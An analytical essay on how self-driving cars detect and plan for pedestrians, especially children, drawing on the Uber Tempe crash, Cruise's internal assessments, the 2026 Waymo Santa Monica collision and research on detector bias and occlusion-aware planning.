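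It also blamed Uber for making such a failure likely. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong, and this operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber seldom reviewed the recordings, even though the checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The unit running the tests had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

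Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The factory-fitted braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

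The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case, according to *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for AI systems.

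Uber knew that people jaywalk. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included practice with motorized dummies. In the terms of ISO 21448, jaywalking was a known scenario. The company prepared its human operators for it but left it out of the software's list of goals. The crash shows that a company can know about a hazard without accounting for it in its code, so it is poor evidence that nobody can foresee what will happen on the road.

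### What Uber changed

After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it could assign pedestrians outside crosswalks the goal of crossing the road. Uber also made the software keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and use them to predict its path.

Uber also removed the one-second delay, in stages. The new software could brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber let deceleration build up four times as fast, which cut the time to reach the old maximum from 1.4 seconds to 0.35. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority, so that the Volvo's own emergency braking could stay on.

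Adding the jaywalking goal would probably not have saved Herzberg by itself, because it applies to pedestrians and the software never classified her as one. Keeping a record of her past positions addresses the fault more directly, since positions leading across the road suggest a crossing however the software classifies the object. This fix is also more general, and should help with a child on a scooter whom the software first takes for a bicycle and then cannot identify, even if no engineer has thought of scooters.

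Tempe also changed the road. The median had a decorative brick area that looked like a footpath leading to where Herzberg crossed, and the city replaced it with rocks.

### The rerun on the recorded data

When NTSB investigators asked Uber what difference its changes would have made, the company ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* includes the results Uber reported. The new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Uber concluded that the car would not have hit her.

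The numbers are plausible. A car travelling at 45 mph is about 80 metres from a point 4 seconds before reaching it. It can stop in that distance by decelerating at about 2.5 metres per second squared, roughly a third of what the old software allowed. The improvement came from recognizing what the object was and where it was going, not from sensing her sooner, since the old software had registered an object more than a second before the 4-second mark. The new software did this early enough that the car would not have needed emergency braking, so the rerun provides little evidence about the changes to that system.

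The early classification is based on sensor data recorded that night, but the avoided collision is partly simulated. Once the new software brakes, the car is no longer where the original car was, so the recorded data no longer match what its sensors would detect.

It is also unclear which change made the difference. The September version included changes the NTSB does not describe, and neither a new goal nor a better memory for positions obviously explains why the software now recognized a pedestrian. The journalist Short (2019) reported that Uber had improved its detection of pedestrians and cyclists, which might explain it. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) uses the Tempe crash to illustrate this kind of difficulty. The predicted path was wrong, but the record does not show whether the error came from the prediction software itself or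 from the wrong labels it received. The paper suggests asking what would have happened if one component had worked correctly and the rest had stayed the same. Uber could have answered that by rerunning the crash with one change at a time, but the NTSB gives only the combined result.

Even with these uncertainties, the rerun is good evidence that developers could fix this particular flaw after the crash. That is a modest achievement, because Uber's engineers had the recording and knew the right answer, and the new version may avoid Herzberg only because they had studied her case. The rerun doesn't show how the new software would handle other behaviour missing from its list of goals, such as a child who runs halfway across, stops and runs back.

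Volvo's simulation was better designed in one respect. It varied the pedestrian's speed and angle, which tests whether a success depends on the exact details of one night. Developers can test many more variations with generated scenarios. They can also test for the underlying weakness directly. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) argues that developers should write precise requirements for perception, such as classifying an object correctly in at least four out of five frames. A developer can check that requirement against any labelled recording of a pedestrian, including recordings in which nobody was hurt.

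The rerun also cannot show whether false alarms increased, because it contains only one scene, and the hazard in it was real. Software that readily predicts crossings may also brake for people who are only waiting at the kerb, and false alarms were the reason for the delay. Uber separately told the NTSB that removing the delay had not led to more hard braking for imaginary hazards, but this is the company's own account and covers only speeds up to 25 mph. A car needs more than three times the distance to stop at 45 mph as at 25 mph, so its software has to predict what people will do from much further away.

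Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission to test there a week later. The company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing in December with two operators in each car, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph. It was still testing within those limits when the NTSB published its findings in November 2019. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving vehicle developer.

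## Cruise, 2023: treating children differently from adults

Uber's software failed in Tempe partly because it never classified Elaine Herzberg consistently. Five years later, internal documents from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, raised the question of whether software that correctly detects a pedestrian also needs to recognize when that pedestrian is a child.

The news site The Intercept reported on the documents on 6 November 2023. The month before, a Cruise car had run over a pedestrian and dragged the victim about 20 feet. California had since revoked the company's licence to run driverless taxis, and Cruise had halted driverless operations across the country.

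### What The Intercept reported and how Cruise answered

According to The Intercept, Cruise noted in internal assessments that its cars might not take extra care around children, and that the system needed to tell children from adults to do so. Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors’ Cruise defends itself from recent allegations* (2023), a TheStreet article, adds that Cruise worried about its cars driving too fast near children and had too little data on situations involving them. After one set of simulations, Cruise could not "rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child". In a test drive, a car hit a child-sized dummy with its side mirror at 28 mph while steering around it. The software had recognized the dummy, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*.

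Cruise's spokesperson, Erik Moser, told TheStreet that the report misrepresented the company. He distinguished detecting an object from classifying it, and said that Cruise's cars had always detected children and would avoid an obstruction before identifying it. He said the material came from tests and simulations, not from experience on the road. He added that the car in the dummy test had been going faster than Cruise allowed on any road, and that the company had since made fixes for each scenario. Cruise also claimed 54% fewer collisions than a human benchmark over its first million driverless miles, but that figure is not specific to children.

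Moser draws a good distinction, but it addresses only part of the charge. A car that detects a child can still pass her too fast or too close, and the dummy test seems to have been a failure of that kind. His point about speed is harder to assess because the article doesn't give Cruise's limit, and 28 mph is ordinary for a city street. He was also right that companies run such tests to find problems before anyone gets hurt. The assessments suggest that Cruise was looking for gaps and finding them, but they don't settle whether it should have kept driving without a human on board before it had closed this one.

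Much of this remains unconfirmed. The later reports rely on The Intercept for the documents, and Cruise told TheStreet that it could not share its data on the scenarios. So outsiders can't check how often the simulated car hit the child, whether an attentive human would have done better, or whether the fixes worked.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an investigation into Cruise's caution around pedestrians three weeks before The Intercept's article. In a letter of 27 November, NHTSA (2023) asked for documents on the system's ability to identify children, people who had fallen over and people in unusual clothing, and to predict what they would do. But when NHTSA (2025) closed the case, its summary did not mention children. Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which ended in a collision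 and three in an injury. In all five collisions, the car had acted to avoid the person. By the time the case closed, Cruise had shut down and none of its software was on public roads.

404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* describes a video of a Cruise car accelerating into a crosswalk while two women and two children were slowly crossing. The car failed to give way to the adults too, so the video is weak evidence of a problem specific to children.

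### Why a child might need a separate category

A four-year-old is about a metre tall, roughly the height of a car's bonnet, so a parked car that hides an adult only to the waist can hide her completely. Once she is in view, a prediction based on her last second of walking goes out of date sooner than it would for an adult, because she takes shorter, quicker steps and may turn and run after a friend without first changing pace.

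Children may also pay less attention to traffic, or read it differently. *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle* compares how adults and children aged 8 to 12 use the car's deceleration and a signal displayed on its outside to decide whether to cross. According to its abstract, researchers know little about how children respond to such signals, so developers can't assume that children will wait for the signal even if adults do.

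If the system labels a pedestrian as a child, its prediction software can give more weight to the chance that the pedestrian will run or turn back, and its planner can slow the car earlier and leave more room. But the label is crude. *The moderating role of visual perception skills* (Davis, Schwebel and colleagues, 2026) used a virtual street to study how children's fearfulness and visual perception relate to their safety as pedestrians, so even children of the same age may need different predictions. Researchers also define "child" differently. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* counts people as children only until puberty, while *VLM-VPI* (2026), which tests a system for adapting a car's behaviour to the pedestrian, includes everyone under 18, even though toddlers and 17-year-olds behave very differently near a road.

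### Treating every pedestrian as able to run

Developers could avoid the classification problem by assuming that anybody might run. The assumption is true, and it would cover adults running for a bus as well as children. Its drawbacks depend on how strictly developers apply it.

Suppose a pedestrian stands w metres from the car's path and could enter it at speed u, so that she reaches it in w/u seconds. The car needs t seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a. Leaving aside the car's length, it can always either stop for her or get past before she arrives if its speed v satisfies

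v ≤ 2a(w/u − t).

Suppose a car reacts in 0.3 seconds, brakes at 7 metres per second squared and is about to pass a pedestrian 2 metres away. If she can only walk, at 1.4 metres per second, the car can pass at about 35 mph. If she can run at 4 metres per second, it has to slow to about 6 mph. A taxi that applied the lower limit to every person on the pavement would have to drive very slowly along any busy street.

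A planner that weighs probabilities avoids that extreme but can err in the other direction. With the penalties from the earlier example, it slows when the chance of a preventable collision reaches 1 in 10,000. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this chance is 1 in 2,000 for a child and 1 in 50,000 for an adult, and that one pedestrian in twenty is a child. A car that can tell them apart slows for the children, but one that can't uses the average, about 1 in 23,000, and doesn't slow for anyone. Using only the general category is then worse for children than using either the cautious rule or the child category.

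Braking for everyone can also injure people. NHTSA (2024) examined 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's software had braked hard. It counted all braking that met thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not it was appropriate, so many of these occasions may have been justified. But it concluded that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, a group that includes pedestrians and cyclists. In August 2024 Cruise filed a software recall (a formal notice to the regulator of a safety defect) for unexpected braking, including braking for a wrongly perceived risk ahead. NHTSA closed the case after Cruise presented data showing fewer hard-braking incidents with the updated software.

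*VLM-VPI* gives some evidence on how much the extra caution helps. Its system uses a model that processes images and text together, and a setting that makes the car respond earlier to some groups. With the same setting for everyone, the tests with children produced 10 conflicts, meaning moments when the car and the child were less than two seconds from colliding. Raising the setting to 1.4 for children cut this to 4, and raising it to 1.6 removed only one more. The counts are small, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

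The system failed to recognize the same share of children in both cases, 3 out of 40, so the improvement came from the extra margin and not from better recognition. A margin of 1.4 for every pedestrian would presumably have protected these children as well, but with earlier and longer interventions for adults. The main argument for a child category is therefore that it avoids unnecessary braking, which lets developers add more caution where it matters.

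Treating children differently also creates a new way to fail, since a child whom the software labels as an adult loses the extra margin. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) tested three tools on 10,000 captioned images, and the best found 75.3% of the images that contained a child. Those images included drawings and partly visible bodies, and a car has advantages over such tools, such as lidar that can measure a person's height. Still, the Tempe crash showed what happens when a sensible prediction depends on a label that the software gets wrong. It is safer to give every pedestrian a reasonable margin and some probability of running, then add caution as the probability that the pedestrian is a child rises. The car then slows slightly when the label is uncertain, and a child mislabeled as an adult still has some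 protection.

### Whether detectors miss children more often

All of this depends on the software detecting the child. The best-known evidence on that point is *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a 2023 study of eight detectors. The researchers labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children in street images from Europe and the United States. On average the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, but results differed greatly between detectors.

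| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade RCNN | 5.12% | 26.57% | 5.2 |
| Faster RCNN | 5.24% | 26.06% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.64% | 42.47% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.36% | 44.33% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.58% | 46.53% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.62% | 53.47% | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.74% | 50.42% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.69% | 61.25% | 1.4 |

The two detectors that missed the fewest adults also missed the fewest children, so better detection overall helps children too. But these two missed children about five times as often as adults, a much higher ratio than the weaker detectors had. Because adults outnumber children 33 to 1 in the data, a developer who watched only the overall miss rate could think the problem was nearly solved while the software still missed a quarter of the children.

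The average miss rate for children rose from 41.25% by day to 63.20% at night, and the gap between children and adults widened slightly. In rain, three of the detectors no longer showed a statistically significant gap, but every miss rate for children in the rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a sample of about twenty. With so few children, a real gap could easily fail to reach significance.

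The finding about age has held up better than the same project's finding about skin tone. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* announced early results in which detection was almost 20% more accurate for adults than for children and just over 7.5% more accurate for light-skinned than for darker-skinned people. In the revised paper, the skin-tone gap is 0.44% and not significant, while the age gap is as large as before. The age gap also persisted when the researchers discarded up to four-fifths of the adults to bring their number closer to that of the children.

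These were research detectors that used single camera images, without a robotaxi's other sensors. Jie Zhang, one of the study's researchers, argued in The Engineer's *Age and race biases found in autonomous vehicle pedestrian detection systems* that carmakers keep their detection software secret but usually build it on the same open-source systems. That makes a similar bias in carmakers' software plausible but doesn't show how large it would be. Miss rates also count every miss equally, while *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that missing someone directly in front of the car matters more than missing someone in a distant crowd. On the other hand, *Bias Behind the Wheel* left out heavily hidden pedestrians, many of whom are probably small children.

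The closest recent test, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), covers newer software but does not label age. It ran eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Hiding a person's hips, knees or ankles raised the miss rate more than hiding the head or shoulders, so someone standing behind a parked car may be especially easy to miss. The detectors also did worse on people seen from the side, as drivers see people crossing, and on people with their legs together. If the same holds for children, a girl standing at the kerb with her legs together may be harder to detect than one who is already running.

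Khoshkdahan and colleagues also measured the effect of the confidence threshold, which developers set. A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and the software ignores any that score below the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased Cascade R-CNN's miss rate from 5.63% to 10.80%. With a lower threshold, the detector would find more children, but the car would also brake needlessly for more shadows and bins.

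### Collecting examples of children

Few datasets label children, which limits the obvious remedy of training the detector on more images of them. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), a project on traffic signals that adapt to slower pedestrians, found only one public dataset that labels children, elderly people and wheelchair users, and retrained five detectors on it. PIE and JAAD, two video datasets that researchers often use to predict whether a pedestrian will cross the road, have none of these labels.

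Recordings of how children move are even scarcer. *A novel method of predictive collision risk area estimation* (2021) extracted the paths of pedestrians and vehicles from security cameras at two crosswalks in Osan, South Korea, one of them in a school zone. But it did not separate children from adults, and it used footage from 8 to 10 a.m. and 6 to 8 p.m., which probably missed most children on their way home from school. The city had installed such cameras partly to deter crime, and using them to study children raises questions of privacy and consent. Sending camera cars past schools to gather more examples raises the same questions.

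Developers most need examples of children running in front of moving cars, but they can't ethically stage them. Children can make mistakes safely on virtual streets, though they may behave more boldly if they know the cars aren't real. Simulated pedestrians avoid the danger altogether. *ARCANE-PedSynth* (2026) generates scenes with several pedestrians, labels which of them will cross and lets researchers control how often pedestrians cross, but it does not model children specifically. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that detectors trained only on synthetic images do much worse on real ones. It therefore inserts virtual pedestrians into real street photographs and adjusts their lighting to match.

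A motorized dummy can make the same dash in front of old and new releases of the driving software, which allows a fair comparison. It can't show how a real child would hesitate, stumble or react to the approaching car, and a developer who tunes the software until it passes may have taught it to recognize the dummy rather than children. A more convincing test would vary the dummy's size, clothing, speed and starting point, include runs that the engineers had not seen, and repeat the runs with an adult-sized dummy. It would also count how often the new release brakes for children who stay on the pavement. A release that passed would still have to cope with a child hidden until the last moment, like the one who ran from behind a stopped vehicle in Santa Monica in 2026.

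## Santa Monica, 2026: a child running from behind a stopped vehicle

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl who was crossing a street near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries, and got up and walked to the kerb. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit her much harder. That may be true, but the federal regulator is asking whether the car was careful enough before she appeared.

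### The collision on 24th Street

The fullest public account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary page from 3 March that draws on video from a school surveillance camera and the car. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. Now empty, it turned left onto 24th Street and drove north in daylight on a dry road.

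Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for the junction the Waymo had just left. The girl got out of the fifth by the right rear door, on the side away from the Waymo. She went to the front of the vehicle and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the very large SUV ahead, a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo had to pass the Suburban before it reached the gap, so the Suburban probably hid her until she stepped out. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, struck her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She came from its left, so she must have crossed most of its width before it hit her.

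The speed limit at that point was 25 mph. The street was still a school zone, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB has not published an impact speed. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the report Waymo had to file with the regulator, gives 6 mph, but that number also comes from Waymo. It also states that the car was within its operational design domain, so Waymo intended its system to handle this street at this hour.

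After the collision, a remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

### Where the early accounts differ

The girl ran out from behind a Suburban that, according to the NTSB, was waiting in line at a stop sign. Most early reports described the SUV as double-parked, including NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation, and Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*. Waymo's crash report fits the NTSB's account, since it mentions vehicles stopped in the opposing lane but not double parking. There may well have been double-parked cars elsewhere on the street, since NHTSA says several were nearby.

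The difference affects how unusual the scene was. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* pointed out that double parking is illegal in California and questioned whether the car would have noticed the child if no vehicle had been double-parked. But if the Suburban's driver was waiting to turn or go straight on, the girl could have been hidden without anyone breaking a parking rule. That would make the scene less unusual, because cars queue outside schools every weekday morning and children get out of them.

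Accounts of her injuries also varied. Axios reported that first responders had examined her and that police did not report any injuries, while Waymo told NHTSA that her injuries were minor. The NTSB also describes them as minor and says she did not need medical transport.

Whether the car had been speeding is also disputed. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that it was probably over the limit moments earlier, because it was doing 17 mph so soon after leaving a 15 mph zone. But the car could have reached that speed by accelerating gently after it left the zone. If it braked at 7 metres per second squared, it took about 12 feet to slow from 17 to 6 mph, which leaves about 28 feet between the end of the zone and the start of braking. Going from 15 to 17 mph in that distance requires accelerating at only about 0.75 metres per second squared.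 The car's records should settle the question. Newton also says the NTSB concluded that the car did not behave recklessly, but the NTSB's page contains no such conclusion.

### Two federal investigations

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26001) on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation system. The agency is examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given how close it was to the school, the drop-off hour and the young pedestrians around it. It is also looking at how the system is meant to behave in and near school zones, whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact.

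The NTSB is looking for the probable cause and intends to issue safety recommendations, but its March page did not include a cause. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol have also met Waymo to review the collision, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. In November 2026, NHTSA began another inquiry, into Waymo's behaviour around school buses. Reuters' report on it, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), mentioned the January investigation but reported no outcome.

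NHTSA's questions to Waymo are public and cover much more than braking. The agency asked how Waymo maps school zones and works out their speed limits, and how many times each car has driven through one. It also asked how the system identifies children, as it had asked Cruise, but this time it added "groups of children". The addition is sensible because a group of children on the pavement is a good sign that there may be another child the sensors can't detect. NHTSA also requested every relevant simulation, and every related design change that Waymo had made in three years or might make in the next 120 days. Waymo replied, but its answers are blanked out in the public copy, so outsiders can't tell whether it has changed anything because of this collision or whether any change worked.

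### How Waymo models an attentive human

Waymo's main defence is that a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to its "peer-reviewed model". The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so a car moving at 14 mph carries more than five times as much energy as the same car at 6 mph. If Waymo's estimate is right, the car's quick braking probably spared her a much worse injury.

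Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), the page the company links to for the model, introduces two papers. One explains when a driver responds to an emergency, and the other uses that explanation to work out how well an ideal driver would avoid a crash.

Human response times are hard to measure on a real road because there is often no clear moment to start timing. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) summarizes the solution that Engström and colleagues proposed in 2022. Timing starts when drivers first see evidence that contradicts their expectations about what other people will do. The evidence then accumulates until the driver accepts that a response is necessary. On 24th Street, a driver passing the Suburban would expect the lane ahead to stay empty. Timing would start when part of the girl came into view, and the driver would brake once it was clear that she was entering the lane.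 As The Robot Report explains, no single response time therefore suits every emergency. Drivers take longer to respond to a car drifting slowly out of its lane than to someone jumping in front of them, because the drifting car gives weak evidence at first.

Waymo combines this timing with a model of how people brake and swerve to create a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Kusano et al. (2023), in the Waymo study *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, explain that the company fitted the model to near-crashes in which the driver was watching the conflict. They add that no real driver can match NIEON, since everybody looks away from the road some of the time. Waymo (2022) also uses NIEON to judge new software releases before they carry passengers.

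Waymo chose a demanding benchmark in one respect, because many real drivers on that street would have been looking at a phone, a mirror or their own children.

The "peer-reviewed" label can apply to a general method, but a journal could hardly have reviewed the 14 mph calculation in the five days between the collision and Waymo's post. The figure is Waymo's own estimate, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. The post doesn't give the distance at which the girl became visible, the modelled driver's response time or how hard that driver braked, though investigators may have these inputs.

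If both drivers braked at 7 metres per second squared from 17 mph, the estimate implies that the Waymo would have been braking for about 3.6 metres before contact and the human for about 1.3. A car at 17 mph covers the difference in 0.3 seconds, so the Waymo would have started braking about that much sooner. That is quite believable for a machine, but it is an advantage in responding to a child who is already in view.

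### What a lower speed would have done

The same figures give an estimate of the speed from which each driver could have stopped in time. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. For the Waymo, that amount was 17² − 6², or 253. If it had started braking at the same place and equally hard, it would therefore have stopped just before reaching the girl from a speed of √253, or about 15.9 mph. For the modelled human, who brakes later, the amount is 17² − 14², or 93, and the starting speed is about 9.6 mph.

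| Starting speed | Contact speed with the Waymo's braking | Contact speed with the modelled human's braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19.3 mph | 23.1 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | 1.7 mph | 12.8 mph |
| 15 mph | No contact | 11.5 mph |
| 12 mph | No contact | 7.1 mph |
| 10 mph | No contact | 2.6 mph |
| 9 mph | No contact | No contact |

A Waymo driving at the 25 mph speed limit would have hit her at about 19 mph, harder than the modelled human driver who started at 17 mph. A human who had already slowed to about 11 mph would have hit her at 6 mph, as the Waymo did, despite responding more slowly. If the Waymo had kept to 15 mph for 40 feet past the end of the stricter zone, it would have stopped about 40 centimetres short of her.

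These numbers are rough because Waymo rounds its speeds. If the starting speed was half a mile an hour above or below 17 mph, the 15.9 mph figure would shift by about the same amount. If the impact speed was well below 6 mph, the figure would be higher.

A bigger simplification is that every driver in the table starts braking at the same place, whatever their speed. In reality, a slower car covers less ground while its driver or software is responding, so it has more room left to brake. Suppose the Waymo took 0.3 seconds to respond, the human took 0.6, and both braked at 7 metres per second squared. The Waymo's threshold then rises from 15.9 to about 16.2 mph, and the human's from 9.6 to about 13. These response times are invented, but the correction would raise the human's threshold whatever the exact values, so the table exaggerates how slowly an attentive person would have had to drive.

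A slower car also arrives later. Covering the last 40 feet at 15 mph instead of 17 takes an extra 0.2 seconds, in which a child running at 4 metres per second moves almost another metre. Since the car's right-hand corner hit the girl, that delay alone might have let her get clear. But this would have been luck, because a child who set off slightly later could have been hit by the middle of the slower car's bumper.

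The 15.9 mph figure also applies only to this girl at the distance where she appeared, so it is not a safe speed for passing a queue of cars outside a school in general. If the Waymo had been two metres closer when she stepped out, the required speed would have been less than 11 mph. A planner has to choose a speed while it is still uncertain where, or whether, a child will appear. The next section covers methods for doing so.

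### Reacting quickly and anticipating

The objection to Waymo's comparison is that a careful driver would not have been in "the same situation". BGR argues that a human would know that children near a school behave unpredictably and that a large parked vehicle may hide one, and would take more care. The driver in the NIEON model seems to start at the car's own speed of 17 mph. If so, the model leaves out this extra care, and it can show how well the car responded but not whether 17 mph was the right speed.

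A driver's expectations could also affect the response. In Engström and colleagues' framework, surprise depends on what the driver expected, so someone who half expects a child to run out should need less evidence before braking. Waymo doesn't say whether it modelled a driver who knew there was a school on the corner.

Waymo's researchers recognize that a test of emergency responses is not a complete test of safety. Kusano et al. describe NIEON as a comparison for the "responder role", in which the car reacts to a conflict someone else started, and include it in a broader safety assessment that also covers how well the car drives when there is no emergency. The problem is mostly with the public statement, which uses the narrower test to present the collision as a demonstration of safety.

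BGR's careful driver may be uncommon, though. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones while many people don't, and that a faster car would have done far more harm. He is surely right about the harm. Investigators could measure how fast people drive past that queue at 8:30, perhaps from the school's own camera. If most slow to 10 mph, Waymo's comparison overstates its car's advantage over human drivers, but the car was already more cautious than most drivers there if they usually do 25.

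It is unclear whether the car was driving slowly as a precaution. It was going 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit, perhaps because its planner had allowed for hidden children beside the queue, or perhaps because it had just turned a corner and was still speeding up. Only the first explanation would suggest that the system anticipates hazards. NHTSA has asked Waymo for renderings of the car's planned paths and of the movements it predicted for the people and vehicles around it. If the car planned to reach 25 mph alongside the Suburban, it wasn't going slowly because of the school.

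The girl was probably out of sight, but the system had ample evidence that children might be nearby. The car had just delivered a passenger to the school's front door at drop-off time, and NHTSA says there were other children and a crossing guard in the area. Passing 30 metres of queuing cars at 10 mph instead of 17 would have added less than three seconds to the trip. A driving instructor would expect a pupil to slow down there, and doing so doesn't require the general intelligence that sceptics say driving demands.

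Riggs also told KQED that the fleet learns as it grows, so that it "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". But that depends on Waymo regarding something as an error. Uber could hardly deny after Tempe that its software had failed, whereas Waymo presents Santa Monica as a success, and a release that beats NIEON by 8 mph would easily pass that comparison. If the company's other checks don't penalize the approach speed, its next release may brake even faster for the next child and still drive past the queue at 17 mph.

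Anticipation should affect how the car drives even when no child appears, so Waymo could test for it without relying on collisions, which are rare. It could compare its cars' speeds past the same school, beside a similar queue, at 8:30 on a school day and on a Sunday, and repeat the comparison with the next release.

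## Planning for pedestrians who are not yet visible

When a car approaches a queue of stopped vehicles, its planner has to choose a speed even though a hidden child might run out. It can't track her before the sensors detect her, but it can calculate where she might be, how soon she could reach the car's path and whether the car could still stop. Researchers represent the hidden child as a set of positions she could reach, a probability or a learned prediction, but the planner relies on the same braking calculations in each case.

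### How fast a car can pass a blind spot

Suppose a car travels at speed v, takes t seconds to respond and then brakes at a constant rate a. It covers a distance vt before the brakes act and v²/2a while they slow it down, so it stops within a distance d if

vt + v²/2a ≤ d.

Multiplying by 2a and completing the square gives (v + at)² ≤ a²t² + 2ad, so the speed limit is

v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

The table assumes hard braking on a dry road, with a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. A response time of 0.3 seconds is plausible for a machine, and 1.2 seconds for a person who was not expecting a hazard.

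| Distance at which the child appears | Limit with a 0.3 s response | Limit with a 1.2 s response |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 33 mph | 23 mph |
| 10 m | 22 mph | 14 mph |
| 5 m | 15 mph | 8 mph |
| 2 m | 8 mph | 3 mph |

The machine's faster response is a large advantage, but if it can see only 5 metres ahead, it still has to drive almost as slowly as a person who can see 10 metres.

Beside a row of parked cars, this rule would stop the car, because the distance to the next gap shrinks to zero as the car approaches it. The rule is too strict because it leaves out the time the child needs to cover the w metres from her hiding place to the car's path. If she moves at speed u, the limit is the same as the earlier one for a visible pedestrian at the roadside, v ≤ 2a(w/u − t).

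| Assumed speed of the hidden pedestrian | Limit if she is 1 m from the car's path | Limit if she is 2 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 m/s (slow walk) | 28 mph | 65 mph |
| 1.4 m/s (ordinary walk) | 13 mph | 35 mph |
| 2 m/s (very fast walk) | 6 mph | 22 mph |
| 4 m/s (run) | None | 6 mph |

These figures assume the 0.3-second response and ignore the car's length, so a child could still run into its side. "None" means no speed rules out contact, because a running child covers the metre in 0.25 seconds, before the car starts to brake. Driving slowly still makes a collision less likely and less severe.

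An extra metre of clearance helps a great deal, and it also lets the sensors see further into the gap. The planner in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) can therefore shift the car sideways within its lane as well as change its speed. The pedestrian's assumed speed, which someone has to choose, matters just as much.

### Every place a pedestrian could reach

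Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich calculates every position a pedestrian could reach in the next few seconds. In *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, Koschi, Pek and colleagues start with a visible pedestrian's position and velocity, allowing for measurement error. They calculate the area she could reach by accelerating in any direction at up to 0.6 metres per second squared and the area she could reach without exceeding 2 metres per second, then keep the overlap.

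The method then uses traffic rules to shrink this area. At first it limits the pedestrian to the pavement and any crossing where she has priority. If she is moving too fast to stop at the kerb, it adds the part of the road where she could stop. If she goes beyond that part, it adds a corridor two metres wide straight across the road.

Koschi and colleagues tested the physical part of the method, without the traffic rules, on recordings of 11 people walking, and the predicted areas always contained them. A running child could easily leave such an area. Someone who starts from rest and accelerates at 0.6 metres per second squared covers 1.2 metres in two seconds, while a child who reaches 4 metres per second within the first second covers about 6. The software raises its limits when it measures a higher speed or acceleration, but it can't take those measurements while the child is hidden.

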